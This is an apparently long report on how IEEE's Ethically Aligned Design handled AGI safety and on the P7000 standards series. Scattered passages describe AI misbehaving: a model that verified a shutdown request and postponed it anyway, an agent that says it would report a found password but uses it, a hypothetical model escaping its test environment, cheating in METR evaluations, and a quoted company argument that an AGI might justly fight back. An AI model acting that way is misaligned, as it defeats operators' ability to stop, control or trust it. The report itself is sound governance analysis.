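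For anyone who wanted IEEE to adopt the chapter's advice, the most important change was where the committee placed that advice. The 2016 draft included the five technical goals in a candidate recommendation, along with long explanations such as the story of how the C programming language became vulnerable to attack. A member who wanted teams to do more safety research but doubted that anyone could "ensure" corrigibility would have had trouble voting on that text.

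In 2017 the committee moved the goals into the background text and added two more, on learning from human feedback and on foreseeing side effects. That left eight short candidate recommendations, including one that teams should make potentially dangerous systems safe by design. IEEE planned a vote only on these recommendations.

The new arrangement allowed members to vote on a short recommendation without having to agree on every research paper behind it, and the committee could update the goals as research progressed. Being able to update the goals was useful for topics like learning from human feedback, on which Christiano and his co-authors published their main paper in June 2017, six months after the first draft.

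But the change also lowered the standing of the chapter's most specific advice. The background now listed transparency, secure test environments, graceful failure and corrigibility among the things teams should aim for, while the text IEEE might formally endorse was more general. A company could follow a recommendation to put more effort into safety without making its systems easier to shut down. The difference had no practical effect, because IEEE left the whole chapter out of the First Edition.

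### A better reason for review boards

In the 2016 draft, the committee argued that review boards would protect researchers from lawsuits and give them "security and peace of mind" about whether their research was appropriate. In 2017 it replaced this with the argument that experts who have no direct stake in a project can examine its risks and ethics with more detachment than the people doing the work.

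These two purposes can lead to different decisions. For example, a board might learn that a model sometimes ignores shutdown commands. If its job is to protect the company, it may ask whether anyone could sue and how to word the report. A board responsible for scrutinising the research should ask how often the model does this, what harm could follow, and whether the project should continue.

The boards would still not be independent, because each organisation would create its own and could dismiss it, as Google later did with DeepMind's health panel. The committee stopped naming Lucid AI as an example, although Lucid's board had been more open than DeepMind's.

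At the end of the chapter, the committee added the Asilomar principles to its case for developing superintelligence for everyone's benefit. More than a thousand AI researchers eventually signed them, so the committee could now cite much broader support than one philosopher's book. This support was not entirely independent, because co-chair Mallah's organisation had held the Asilomar conference. The principles are also blunter about risk than the 2016 chapter. Under the twenty-first, people should plan against "catastrophic or existential risks", whereas the committee had avoided both adjectives in 2016.

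### "Alleged" AGI

The overview at the front of the draft became more guarded while the committee was adding evidence and definitions to the chapter. In 2016 the executive summary introduced the chapter in almost the committee's own words, stating that AGI "may have a transformative effect on the world" and listing the four issues without comment.

In the 2017 overview, IEEE placed the subject under the heading "Future Technology Concerns" and wrote of "Alleged" AGI. IEEE also wrote that, according to "some theories", unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems approach AGI. A few dozen pages later, the committee made the same claim without attributing it to anyone else.

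"Alleged" is an odd choice because people use it for something that somebody claims has happened, such as a theft, and the committee did not claim that AGI existed. "Hypothetical" would have been accurate and just as noncommittal. "Some theories" is a fairer description of the argument that AI will seek resources and resist shutdown, which in 2017 rested almost entirely on reasoning about imaginary agents. It understates the evidence for the argument about badly chosen objectives, because researchers had already watched simple systems earn high scores in ways nobody intended.

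Someone who read only the overview could easily conclude that IEEE was passing on a speculative worry, but in the chapter a group of specialists took the danger seriously and told research teams what to do about it. The contrast suggests that the committee had not persuaded everyone involved in the document, though it doesn't show who objected or why.

### A complaint about fear

At least one company thought even the first draft too alarming. On 12 January 2017, during the public comment period, the research team of Artificial General Intelligence Inc. published a response on the blogging site Steemit, accusing IEEE of creating "nothing more than hype and fear" and of potentially slowing an important technology.

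The company made three main arguments:

- Nobody had established that AGI was close, and no publicly known system came near to being dangerous.
- IEEE had not separated research from products. A driverless car can kill someone, so its makers should have to think about ethics, but the same demands could burden or even stop pure research.
- Rules that put human well-being first would in effect make AGI a slave. An AGI would have to set its own goals to deserve the name, it might resent its position, and by human standards it would then be justified in fighting back.

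The 2017 chapter does not name the company, and the committee may have had other reasons for its changes, but several of the changes bear directly on these arguments. On timing, many researchers in the survey expected AGI within decades, which suggests that it is not an immediate danger but is close enough to take seriously. The 2016 chapter had not called AGI imminent either. It argued that teams should start work on safety before they have a dangerous system, which holds even if AGI is a long way off.

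The new wording about the design lifecycle helps answer the second argument. If safety gets harder to add as a project goes on, a team that waits until it has a product will already have made its most important choices. The company was right, though, that the committee drew no clear line between research and products. The committee wanted review boards involved from the start of any project to build very capable AI. Finding impartial experts and answering their questions could take a small research group a lot of time, and the committee did not suggest a lighter procedure for early experiments.

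The third argument assumes that AGI would be human-like, an assumption the committee explicitly warned against in the 2017 draft. Under that draft's definition, a system can be extremely intelligent while pursuing goals that somebody else gave it, and it need not resent them or anything else. The conflict that the committee expected from instrumental goals does not depend on resentment either.

The company's concern about slavery is harder to dismiss if some future system has feelings or interests that matter. In 2016 the committee listed the moral weight of AI systems among the questions researchers would face. It also wanted every system to allow its operators to shut it down and change it, but did not explain what operators should do if the system has moral weight. The warning about human-like minds does not settle this question, since people have duties to animals, whose minds are also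 unlike human ones.

The company's complaint is also somewhat inconsistent. It called IEEE "overly paranoid" about a danger nobody had shown to exist, but then said that mistreating AGI could lead to a revolt humanity might be unable to stop. This theory is a rather weak reason to do less safety research, though it is a reason to do a different kind.

### Comments on the second draft

IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* lists more than seventy public submissions on the 2017 draft, sixteen of them from groups of students at the University of Virginia. Other contributors include the chip maker Intel; the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights; and GoodAI, a Czech company working towards general AI. IEEE changed only the font and spacing of the submissions before publishing them.

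Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, commented on the recommendation that dangerous systems should be safe by design (page 79). He agreed in theory but noted that companies often fail to make even existing automated systems safe by design. He mostly blamed managers, who cut safety work to save time and money under pressure from customers and competitors. He thought the best remedy was to make companies pay for the harm their products cause, so that safety would make commercial sense.

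Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping some safety work, and that this creates a 1% chance of an accident costing other people $5 billion. The expected damage is $50 million. If the company pays nothing after an accident, it profits by taking the risk. If it must pay for everything, the saving is no longer worth it, which is what Vlad wanted. But a company with only $500 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million and skipping the work is profitable again. Vlad's remedy therefore works well for ordinary accidents and less well for the catastrophes that concerned the AGI committee, because no company could pay for them.

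His comment still identifies a gap. The committee asked research teams to adopt better habits but offered little to change their employers' incentives. Rivalry between AI companies has since made that omission look more serious.

Some of Vlad's remarks on other chapters also conflict with the AGI committee's advice. He wanted engineers to make systems as ethically neutral as possible and let users set the values, much as a knife maker leaves the knife's use to the buyer. The committee wanted good outcomes that did not depend on the operators' virtue. Vlad's approach may suit a household robot whose owners have different customs, but it is a poor fit for a system powerful enough to change world politics, because a single malicious user could do enormous damage.

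He also doubted that people could always understand advanced AI, even if its designers hid nothing. Engineers often use AI because a problem is too complex for them, and the solution may be too complex as well. He saw this as a trade-off between risks and benefits that the people affected should help decide. The AGI committee had asked for enough understanding to be sure that a system would avoid dangerous failures. If Vlad is right, that goal is no less desirable, but a team might have to give up some capability to reach it.

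Other contributors disagreed about oversight. Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources for 27 years, wanted IEEE to rely on individuals' judgement instead of "watchdogs and bodies". She also objected to images of robots taking over, because she thought sustainability campaigns had shown that frightening people does not work. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer, asked IEEE to recommend a way to create unbiased third-party checks, citing banking, car manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and tobacco as industries that had failed to regulate themselves.

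## Why the 2019 edition has no chapter on general AI

IEEE published the First Edition in March 2019 without the AGI chapter, although it still listed Bourgon and Mallah as the committee's chairs. On page 8, IEEE says it could not include three chapters "for timing reasons". The other two were on autonomous weapons and on extended reality, which includes virtual reality headsets and other technology that mixes real and computer-generated surroundings. IEEE said the chapters could appear later in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another publication, once they had "completed their review and been accepted by IEEE". So the AGI chapter had not finished its review when the edition came out, and IEEE had not promised to accept it.

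The 2017 draft had thirteen sections. The First Edition kept ten of them and added an opening chapter on how the parts fit together, for a total of eleven. The three left out included the sections on AGI and weapons, whose committees had published their first drafts in 2016. The committees on affective computing, policy, classical ethics and well-being published theirs a year later, yet all four got chapters into the First Edition, so if the AGI committee ran out of time, that needs some explaining.

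### What a chapter had to pass

The programme began with fairly light supervision. The Standards Board of the Standards Association oversaw it, according to IEEE (2018). The committees wrote the drafts, and Eileen Lach, IEEE's general counsel at one time, read all of the final text of both drafts and edited it from a legal standpoint. Her role is described in a 2019 personal history of the project by John Havens, the programme's executive director, who stated that the views were his own.

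After the 2017 draft, the committees read the public comments and revised their sections. IEEE later reported that vetting had taken place within the programme's global community, but did not mention the vote it had planned. Lach and Karen Bartleson, IEEE's president in 2017, chaired an editing committee that also worked on the First Edition.

The edition then had to pass a review by the Global Public Policy Committee, which belongs to IEEE's Board of Directors. The drafts had probably avoided this review. IEEE explained the change in a December 2018 document on the resolution that the Standards Association's Board of Governors passed in support of the work. The review "became necessary" because the First Edition would contain full recommendations, including a set on public policy, and the Global Initiative was a formal part of IEEE. The edition therefore counted as a policy statement by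 an IEEE unit.

The published edition has almost the same passage but omits the sentence about the Global Public Policy Committee. Someone who reads only that edition could easily conclude that the volunteers had reviewed each other's chapters. According to the December text, a committee close to the top of IEEE was also involved.

Without such reviews, two units of a large membership organisation could give governments contradictory advice. IEEE's current rules, which may differ from those of 2018, let any unit write a policy statement on matters within its geographic or technical scope. The unit's governing body must approve the statement, and the unit must then submit it to a central body, now called the Global Policy Caucus.

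IEEE names four things that the reviewers of the First Edition considered:

- whether the chapters were consistent with each other
- how mature each chapter was
- whether the text agreed with IEEE's existing policy statements
- whether IEEE could stay neutral, and so credible, in areas where it might become active later

The AGI chapter could have conflicted with at least two of these. One was consistency, since the programme had decided to avoid the term "AI" as vague, but the chapter's title used "artificial" and "intelligence" twice. A new title might have fixed this, and the mixed reality committee did change its name to extended reality.

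Maturity would have been harder to judge. Reviewers can check a chapter on personal data against existing law and company practice, but there was no existing AGI to check the AGI chapter against. There was also no agreed way to test the committee's claim that some designs probably cannot be aligned. Reviewers might reasonably have asked for more work on that claim even if they thought it was true.

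The neutrality criterion seems most relevant to autonomous weapons, because governments were already arguing about whether to ban them and IEEE has members worldwide. IEEE published the personal data committee's chapter even though the committee had inspired four standards projects by 2019, on data privacy, children's data, employers' data and personal AI agents, so possible future work by IEEE did not automatically keep a chapter out.

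### The three subjects after 2019

IEEE returned to two of the three subjects in separate publications. In 2021 a group of experts working with the Standards Association published a report on the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons. The same year, an IEEE programme on the ethics of extended reality began publishing reports, including one on the loss of anonymity and privacy.

Extended reality was an easier subject to keep working on. People could buy the headsets, and researchers could test whether a recording of someone's head and hand movements was enough to identify them. A group could write a useful report on that one problem without predicting what virtual reality would be like in thirty years. The AGI committee's recommendations depended much more on each other. Its advice on review boards, for instance, makes most sense to someone who already accepts that capable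 systems may be dangerous and hard to correct. IEEE returned to very capable AI when it relaunched the whole programme.

IEEE publishes every version of *Ethically Aligned Design* under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, so a working group could have started from the committee's 2017 chapter without waiting for IEEE to accept it. By 2019, however, none of the standards projects named the AGI committee as its inspiration. The project on fail-safe design, the closest in subject, named only the IEEE Reliability Society as its supporter.

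### What survives in the First Edition

The executive summary of the First Edition does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It lists warnings of harm to privacy, discrimination, loss of skills, economic damage, threats to critical infrastructure, and "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being". The last two could include a catastrophe, but a reader would more likely think of a power cut or children spending too much time with machines.

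Some of the committee's concerns do have relatives among the eight general principles and in the rest of the summary:

| The AGI chapter | The nearest idea in the First Edition's summary |
|---|---|
| Operators should be able to shut a system down and change it | People should keep effective control over decisions that nobody should delegate to machines |
| Operators should understand a system well enough to rule out dangerous failures | The basis of any particular decision should always be discoverable |
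| Good outcomes should not depend on the operators' virtue | Creators should guard against all potential misuses and risks |
| Teams should build secure environments for testing | Operators should have the knowledge and skill for safe operation |
| Developers should create superintelligence only for the benefit of all | Creators should treat human well-being as a primary measure of success |

The resemblances are fairly loose. The principle on misuse requires creators to guard against risks "in operation". Suppose an unreleased model breaks out of its test environment and into another company's computers while its developer is still training it. Nobody has misused the model, and it is not in operation in the usual sense. A determined reader could still apply the broad phrase "all potential misuses and risks", but it would not help the developer's engineers foresee the problem. The AGI committee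 had told engineers to expect trouble during development and to build secure environments for that work.

The competence principle is about people, so a power company that installs an AI system would have to train its staff and make sure they followed the instructions, including those for switching it off. This is good advice, and many accidents happen because someone ignored it. But the training would be of limited use if the system had found a way to keep running after staff pressed the switch, which the committee's advice on corrigibility was meant to prevent.

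IEEE's recommendation on human control has a similar gap. It wants governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never hand over to machines. A government might include the launch of nuclear weapons, which would make one route to catastrophe much less likely. This approach helps when the danger comes from people giving a machine too much authority, but it doesn't address a machine that acquires resources and influence nobody gave it, which also worried the AGI committee.

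The First Edition's transparency principle is stricter in one way, because it requires that the basis of every decision be discoverable, whereas the committee asked teams to work towards transparency. But the principle concerns particular decisions, so an investigator could satisfy it by finding out after a crash why a driverless car failed to brake. The committee wanted operators to understand a system well enough to prevent such a failure.

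The First Edition also states, in the summary of its law chapter, that autonomous and intelligent systems should be subject to property law. This bears on a question the committee left open, whether an AI system might have moral weight. Property law fits a warehouse robot, but if a future system had interests that mattered morally, owning it would at least need a justification.

An AGI would probably count as an "autonomous and intelligent system" under the First Edition's definitions, so the principles would apply to it. But they would also apply to much simpler systems, such as a film recommendation service that learns from its past suggestions. The definitions do not distinguish such a service from a system that works across many domains and redesigns itself, and that difference was the reason for having a separate chapter.

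### Did IEEE lose its nerve?

Readers may suspect that IEEE dropped the chapter because it found the subject embarrassing, and there is some evidence of unease. IEEE had already called AGI "alleged" in the overview of the 2017 draft. Havens also recalls that at the 2016 meeting in The Hague, the committees called the problems in their chapters "concerns" until Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher on the executive committee, pointed out that this might sound negative. They changed the word to "issues". People with that worry might well have preferred an edition without a chapter on the dangers of superintelligence.

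Neither piece of evidence is strong. The change to "issues" applied to every chapter, including those on privacy and law. The First Edition also uses "alleged" in its summary of the classical ethics chapter, a chapter that passed the review, where it refers to the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" of intelligent machines. The word may reflect an editor's caution about any large claim for what machines can do.

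There are also reasons to doubt that anyone was trying to push the AGI committee out. IEEE had published the committee's chapter twice, the second time at greater length. Lach, the person most likely to object on legal grounds, had edited both versions, and IEEE and Havens credit her with helping to start the programme. Mallah sat on the programme's executive committee in 2019. None of this rules out an objection from the Global Public Policy Committee, whose members may have had no earlier connection with the project. But an objection to superintelligence would not explain the loss of the extended reality chapter.

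A more plausible version of the suspicion is that the chapter took longer to approve because it was contentious. For example, reviewers might have accepted most chapters after one round of changes but sent the AGI chapter back for a second. If each round took two months and the edition went to press after three months, the chapter would have missed the deadline. IEEE could then truthfully say that it had left the chapter out because of timing, although disagreement about the subject had caused the delay. This would also explain how an older chapter fell behind newer ones. It is a guess, and Havens's history ends in 2017, before the review.

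The deadline was also a choice. The Board of Governors praised the programme for reaching "extraordinary consensus" in less than three years, so its supporters were proud of its speed. By December 2018, ten chapters were close to publication, and companies, universities and standards groups were waiting to use them. Delaying all ten for the sake of three others would have been hard to justify unless someone thought that one of the three was essential.

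### A turn towards nearer problems

By then the programme's leaders had put much of their energy into other subjects. Havens says one of the programme's achievements he is proudest of is an April 2017 event at the European Parliament on replacing gross domestic product as the main measure of success. Well-being became the second of the eight general principles. After criticism that the first draft reflected mainly Western views, the programme added Confucian, Shinto and Ubuntu ethics.

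Even some people who worried about extreme risks wanted more attention to the near future. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, had reportedly helped with the AGI section in The Hague. At the programme's second meeting, in Austin, Texas, in June 2017, he told participants to work harder to imagine good outcomes from AI as well as risks. He wanted them to look five to ten years ahead. Havens agreed and found this range the most difficult, because it meant working out how a company could explain an automated decision to the public or be held accountable for it.

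These interests help explain why the 2019 edition could go ahead without the AGI chapter. The document had grown by 2017, and most of the new material was unrelated to that chapter, so the edition still looked complete without it. The interests do not explain why IEEE left the chapter out, since the chapter on classical ethics is hardly a response to an urgent harm and extended reality products were already on sale.

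Other AI ethics guidelines were moving the same way. In 2019 Anna Jobin and two colleagues compared 84 sets of them and found that they were converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. IEEE's eight principles overlap with much of this list. None of the five is specific to AGI, although catastrophic risk could fall under avoiding harm.

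The European Commission's expert group on AI is a particularly close comparison, because Rossi and several other leaders of IEEE's programme were members. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out in April 2019, a month after the First Edition. The group included a short passage on possible longer-term concerns, and noted in a footnote that some people took AGI and superintelligence seriously while many others thought them unrealistic. That one sentence publicly recorded the disagreement, and IEEE could have done something similar in 2019 while the full chapter was under review.

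The guidelines that discussed AGI, such as the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter, mostly came from people who expected it or were trying to build it. IEEE, a broad engineering society, had less reason to raise the subject, so the two drafts that covered it were more unusual than the 2019 edition.

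## What the P7000 standards cover and how they are made

According to IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design* and its authors had inspired eleven standards projects by December 2017, numbered P7000 to P7010. Eight had led to published documents by 2026. A standard must pass a more formal process than the drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* did, including a vote with a fixed threshold.

### From proposal to published standard

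IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* contains the current rules of the Standards Association (IEEE SA). The main steps are:

1. A standards committee, usually part of one of IEEE's technical societies, files a project authorisation request. This form gives the proposed standard's title, scope, purpose and need. If the Standards Board approves it, the project normally has four years, and the board can extend the deadline.
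2. A working group writes the draft. Anyone interested may attend its meetings, and participants must disclose their employers. In some projects each person has a vote, while in others each company, university or government body has one.
3. IEEE SA forms a balloting group, which should have at least ten members if they vote as individuals. Members classify themselves by interest, for example as producers or users, and no category may make up more than a third of the group.
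4. The group votes for at least 30 days, and the public can comment for 60. The working group must consider every comment. If it makes substantive changes, the balloting group gets another chance to vote.
5. A review committee examines the result and advises the Standards Board, which decides whether to approve the standard.
6. IEEE publishes the standard, which normally becomes inactive after ten years unless a working group revises it.

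Drafting takes six months to more than three years, and balloting six months to more than a year, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022).

For a ballot to succeed, at least 75% of the group must return a vote, and fewer than 30% of the returned votes may be abstentions. The draft then needs approval from at least 75% of those who vote to approve or object. An objection counts against the draft only if it comes with a comment, which encourages critics to explain what they want changed. If 50 members approve, 20 object with comments and 10 abstain, approval is 50 out of 70, or 71%, and the draft fails. But if five of the objectors gave no comment, approval is 50 out of 65, or 77%, and the draft passes.

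Consensus can still rest on very few people. In a balloting group of ten, a ballot is valid if eight members respond. If two of those eight abstain, the draft can pass with five approvals and one objection.

According to IEEE SA, the review committee must confirm that the working group followed the procedures and that the ballot shows consensus. Because this is mainly a check on the process, the technical quality of a standard depends heavily on who helped write it and who voted.

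### How a voluntary standard can become binding

An IEEE standard is not binding by itself. IEEE calls the use of its standards "wholly voluntary" in the legal notices it prints with them. It distinguishes standards, which contain mandatory requirements, from recommended practices, which describe preferred procedures, and guides, which suggest alternatives. But a standard's requirements are mandatory only for someone who wants to claim conformity.

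A contract can make a standard binding. If a hospital's contract for a care robot requires it to meet a transparency standard, a manufacturer that ignores the standard breaks the contract. Governments are large customers, and IEEE published a standard in 2025 on how they should buy AI and automated decision systems. Certification can also help, because a buyer may trust an outside assessor more than the manufacturer. IEEE runs a certification programme for AI ethics.

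A regulator can make a standard compulsory by citing it in a rule. A court can treat a widely used standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, even if no law requires it. In the United States, a policy known as OMB Circular A-119 directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own where practical. IEEE SA supported changes to the circular that would strengthen the government's role in developing and using such standards.

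Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard can be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. IEEE is not one of these bodies, so conforming to IEEE 7000 or 7001 does not by itself give a company this presumption.

Standards organisations often charge for their documents, but IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)* announces free access to its standards on AI ethics and governance.

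### The projects and the committees behind them

The table below covers the main projects in the series. The statuses come from two IEEE SA lists, *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* as of January 2026 and *PARs Under Development* as of July. Neither list includes the committee that proposed each project, so the last column is only partly filled.

| Number | Subject | Status in 2026 | Proposed by |
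|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns during system design | Standard, 2021 | |
| 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Standard, 2021 | General principles committee |
| 7002 | Data privacy | Standard, 2022 | Personal data committee |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Standard, 2024 | |
| P7004 | Children's and students' data | In development (January) | Personal data committee |
| 7005 | Employers' use of data | Standard, 2021 | Personal data committee |
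| P7006 | Personal AI agents | Not listed | Personal data committee |
| 7007 | Formal vocabularies for ethical robotics | Standard, 2021 | |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and AI | In development (January) | |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design | Standard, 2024 | |
| P7009.1 | Intervening when systems behave anomalously | In development (January) | |
| 7010 | Effects on human well-being | Recommended practice, 2020 | |
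| P7010.1 | Companies' environmental and social goals | In development (July) | |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | In development (July) | |
| 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Standard, 2025 | |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | Not listed | |
| 7014 | Emulated empathy | Standard, 2024 | |
| 7014.1 | Emulated empathy in general-purpose AI partners | Recommended practice, 2026 | |
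| P7015 | Data and AI literacy | In development (January) | |
| P7016, P7016.1 | Metaverse systems and educational metadata | In development (July) | |
| P7017 | Human-robot interaction | In development (July) | |
| P7018 | Security of generative AI models | In development (January) | |
| P7019 | AI governance and Earth law | In development (July) | |
| P7020 to P7025, P7027 | Various, including AI agents in business | In development (July) | |

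The personal data committee claims four of these projects. The general principles committee recommended a transparency standard in the 2016 draft and noted that IEEE had set up P7001 in response. No project is known to have come from the AGI committee. IEEE had credited it with none by 2019, and nothing in the later titles or scopes suggests a link to it.

A standards project needs people willing to run it for years. Katryna Dow, who co-chaired the personal data committee, also chaired P7006, according to DataEthics.eu. The co-chairs of the AGI committee worked for non-profits that focused mainly on research and advocacy, and they may have had better uses for their time. An enthusiastic chair does not guarantee a result, however. P7006 was missing from IEEE's portfolio in January 2026.

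### IEEE 7000: from values to requirements

IEEE 7000-2021 is a procedure for finding out what matters ethically to the people a new system will affect, and turning this into engineering requirements. Its scope covers the stages of concept exploration and development, so it fits the AGI committee's advice to start early. The procedure has five parts:

1. **Explore the context.** The team describes how people will use the system, where they will use it, and whom else it could affect.
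2. **Elicit and rank values.** The team and stakeholders consider the system's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties it might bring into play. These questions come from utilitarian, virtue and duty ethics, and the team can add other ethical traditions. Management takes part in deciding which values have priority.
3. **Define ethical requirements.** The team works out what the system must do, or avoid, to respect each value.
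4. **Design according to risk.** The team turns the ethical requirements into system requirements. It considers how the design could fail to respect a value, how likely and how serious this would be, and which controls would reduce the risk.
5. **Manage transparency.** Throughout the project, the team records its reasoning and shares suitable information with stakeholders.

Suppose a company is designing an app that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. Relatives want to know about missed doses, but some patients value their privacy. The company prioritizes privacy and adopts the ethical requirement that patients control who sees their records. The system requirement is that sharing is off until the patient turns it on. The team then notices that a software update could reset this choice, so it adds a test that every update must pass before release. The test turns a vague promise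 to "respect privacy" into something an engineer can check.

A developer of a large general-purpose model would have trouble with the first part, because the same model might help a pupil with homework, write software for a bank, and operate machinery. Its stakeholders include nearly everyone. The developer could apply the procedure to each important use but could not list them all before release. The developer could also treat the model's general abilities as part of the context and consider what would happen if the model misused them.

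Concerns about loss of control could enter the process this way. If stakeholders value human control, the team might require that an authorised operator can always stop the model. The system requirement might be that the model stops at once when it receives a signed request. In the risk analysis, the team would then have to consider cases like the one Biyani and colleagues observed, in which a model verified a shutdown request and postponed it anyway.

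But the procedure does not require a team to raise this concern, and it does not set an acceptable level of danger. Two companies could both follow IEEE 7000 conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about the same model. One might judge a 1% chance of a serious escape from a test environment unacceptable, while the other accepts it after adding a monitor. Risk analysis works best when engineers can estimate how often something fails, and for a kind of failure that has never happened, the estimate may be little more than a guess.

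### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

A team that conforms to IEEE 7000 has followed a process, while IEEE 7001-2021 also lets an assessor grade the resulting system. The scope of IEEE 7001 calls for "measurable, testable levels of transparency", and the standard covers robots and software, including systems that use machine learning. Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, explained the draft with his colleagues in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency* (2021).

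The working group began from the fact that different people need different information. It distinguished five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Each group has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the highest level. For ordinary users, the scale is roughly:

| Level | What the user gets |
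|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the system's latest action, on request |
| 4 | An explanation of what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

A system can score differently on different scales. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might come with an excellent manual but keep no records for investigating a fire. A buyer can use the scales to specify levels before development, and an assessor can use them to grade an existing product. The standard does not impose the same level on every product, since a care robot needs more transparency than a toy.

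It is hard to show that a chatbot reaches level 3 on the users' scale, even though it will explain an answer when a user asks why. Winfield and colleagues' definition of transparency requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and a language model can produce a sensible explanation that has little to do with what influenced its answer. The developer would therefore need evidence that the explanations are accurate, and nobody has a reliable general method for providing it.

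Level 4 is harder still, because an AI agent may not do what it says it would. A user might ask what it would do if it found a password during a task. The agent may answer that it would report the password, but then use it in a real task. An accurate answer at level 4 would bring operators closer to the understanding the AGI committee wanted, but only for situations somebody thought to ask about.

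The scale for accident investigators is more practical for present-day models. An early IEEE SA description gives the example of an event data recorder in a self-driving car. The equivalent for an AI agent is a secure log of the instructions and data it received and the commands it ran. If the agent broke into another company's computers, investigators could reconstruct the attack from the log. The log alone would not stop the attack, although a monitor that read it immediately might.

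### Catastrophic risk in the series

IEEE describes each project in its portfolio with a short scope, usually one sentence. A comparison of the scopes with the AGI chapter's main concerns gives this result:

| Concern | In the scopes and titles | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence | Absent | None |
| General capability | Present | 7014.1, on empathy in general-purpose AI, and P7018, on the security of generative models |
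| Loss of control or resistance to shutdown | Absent | P7009.1, on interventions when a system behaves anomalously |
| Manipulation of people | Present | P7008, on hidden suggestions that influence users |
| Self-improvement | Absent | None |
| Catastrophe or harm to humanity | Absent | P7009.1, on "unacceptable risk of harm" |

The series now covers general-purpose models, but in connection with familiar problems. IEEE 7014.1 concerns AI that acts as a person's partner and imitates empathy, and P7018 concerns security risks and leaks of private data. A secure model is harder for criminals to steal or misuse, which could prevent some catastrophes, but this kind of security does not stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal.

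P7008's scope includes hidden manipulation of a user's behaviour or emotions, which is close to the AGI committee's fear that a capable system would manipulate its operators. But the project deals with deliberately designed nudges, such as a robot that encourages its owner to exercise. A system that learns to deceive its developer during training is a different engineering problem, even if the two sometimes look alike.

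IEEE 7010 covers large-scale harm, although its scope does not mention catastrophe. According to *IEEE standards on AI*, a summary by the Norwegian research centre NorwAI, the standard is meant to protect the well-being of individuals, populations and societies. Developers choose indicators of well-being, collect and analyse data from users and others affected, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. If a popular chatbot gradually made millions of people lonelier, this process could reveal the problem in time to fix it. It would be much less useful against a sudden disaster, because there might be no next round of data collection.

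IEEE has not made catastrophic risk the declared subject of any project in the table. However, the full texts of 7002, 7003, 7005, 7007, 7010, 7012, 7014 and 7014.1 could mention severe or unfamiliar dangers that their scopes omit. The unfinished projects are even harder to judge because their working groups can still change the drafts. The fail-safe standard needs a closer look because its methods could apply to a dangerous AI system, whatever its scope leaves out.

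### Whether standards can carry safety norms for advanced AI

Peter Cihon, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that standards can spread good practice between countries without a new treaty. Companies adopt standards because customers and business partners expect it, and World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards. Standards could also build trust between competing developers. A company may be more willing to spend three months on safety tests if it can see that its rivals do the same tests.

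Cihon did not think existing projects were enough. He warned that standards bodies were concentrating on market efficiency and might neglect responsible deployment and safety in basic research, and noted that leading AI research organisations with these concerns were largely absent from standards work. The P7000 series supports his point, since AI safety researchers wrote a chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* but the projects that followed came from people with other priorities.

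A common objection is that reaching consensus takes too long. In May 2018 IEEE announced P7011, on news sources, and P7012, on privacy terms. OpenAI released its first GPT model the following month. The authorisation form in Customer Commons' *P7012* expected the first ballot in July 2019 and the project's completion in February 2025. P7012 became a standard in 2025, about seven years after the announcement, and P7011 was still in development in July 2026. IEEE routinely extends projects. For example, IEEE SA's *NesCom recommendations* (2025) would extend a project on communication between drones to the end of 2027.

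Delay matters less for a format for recording an AI agent's actions, which could remain useful for many years, than for a list of the most dangerous abilities of current models, which would soon be out of date. IEEE also allows trial-use standards for very new technologies. These expire after three years, and users can comment before a working group decides whether to write a full standard. A trial-use standard can be replaced sooner than a full one, but it may take just as long to write because it still needs an authorised project and a successful ballot.

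Industry influence is another problem, though IEEE's rules provide some protection. Producers can't make up more than a third of a balloting group, so they can't approve a standard by themselves, but they can block one. Suppose a group of 90 includes 30 producers, everyone votes, and all the producers object with comments. Approval is 60 out of 90, or 67%, and the draft fails even though every other member supports it. IEEE requires standards committees to watch for dominance by any interest group, but producers may sincerely object to an expensive safety rule.

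Companies also have an advantage before the vote, because they can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years, while a small charity may not be able to spare anyone. But excluding companies would cause problems too, because their engineers often know the most about how a system works and which requirements are practical.

The lack of enforcement is the most serious objection for catastrophic risk. Contracts and certification can make a standard effective when a developer needs to satisfy customers. But a company can run its most capable model only for its own research, with no customer to ask for conformity. If that model escaped its test environment, it could harm people who had never bought anything from the company. Only a law, or a commitment that outsiders could enforce, would reliably cover this case.

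Standards also depend on engineers having a method that works. Developers still cannot ensure that an advanced AI system is corrigible, so a working group could more usefully standardise how they measure corrigibility than write that every system "shall" have it. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, so two laboratories using different rules could report very different figures for the same model. A standard could fix the counting rule, or it could specify the kinds and number of shutdown requests that every developer must test and require developers to publish the failure rate. Regulators and customers would still have to decide what rate is acceptable, but they could compare models.

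## The fail-safe standard, IEEE 7009-2024

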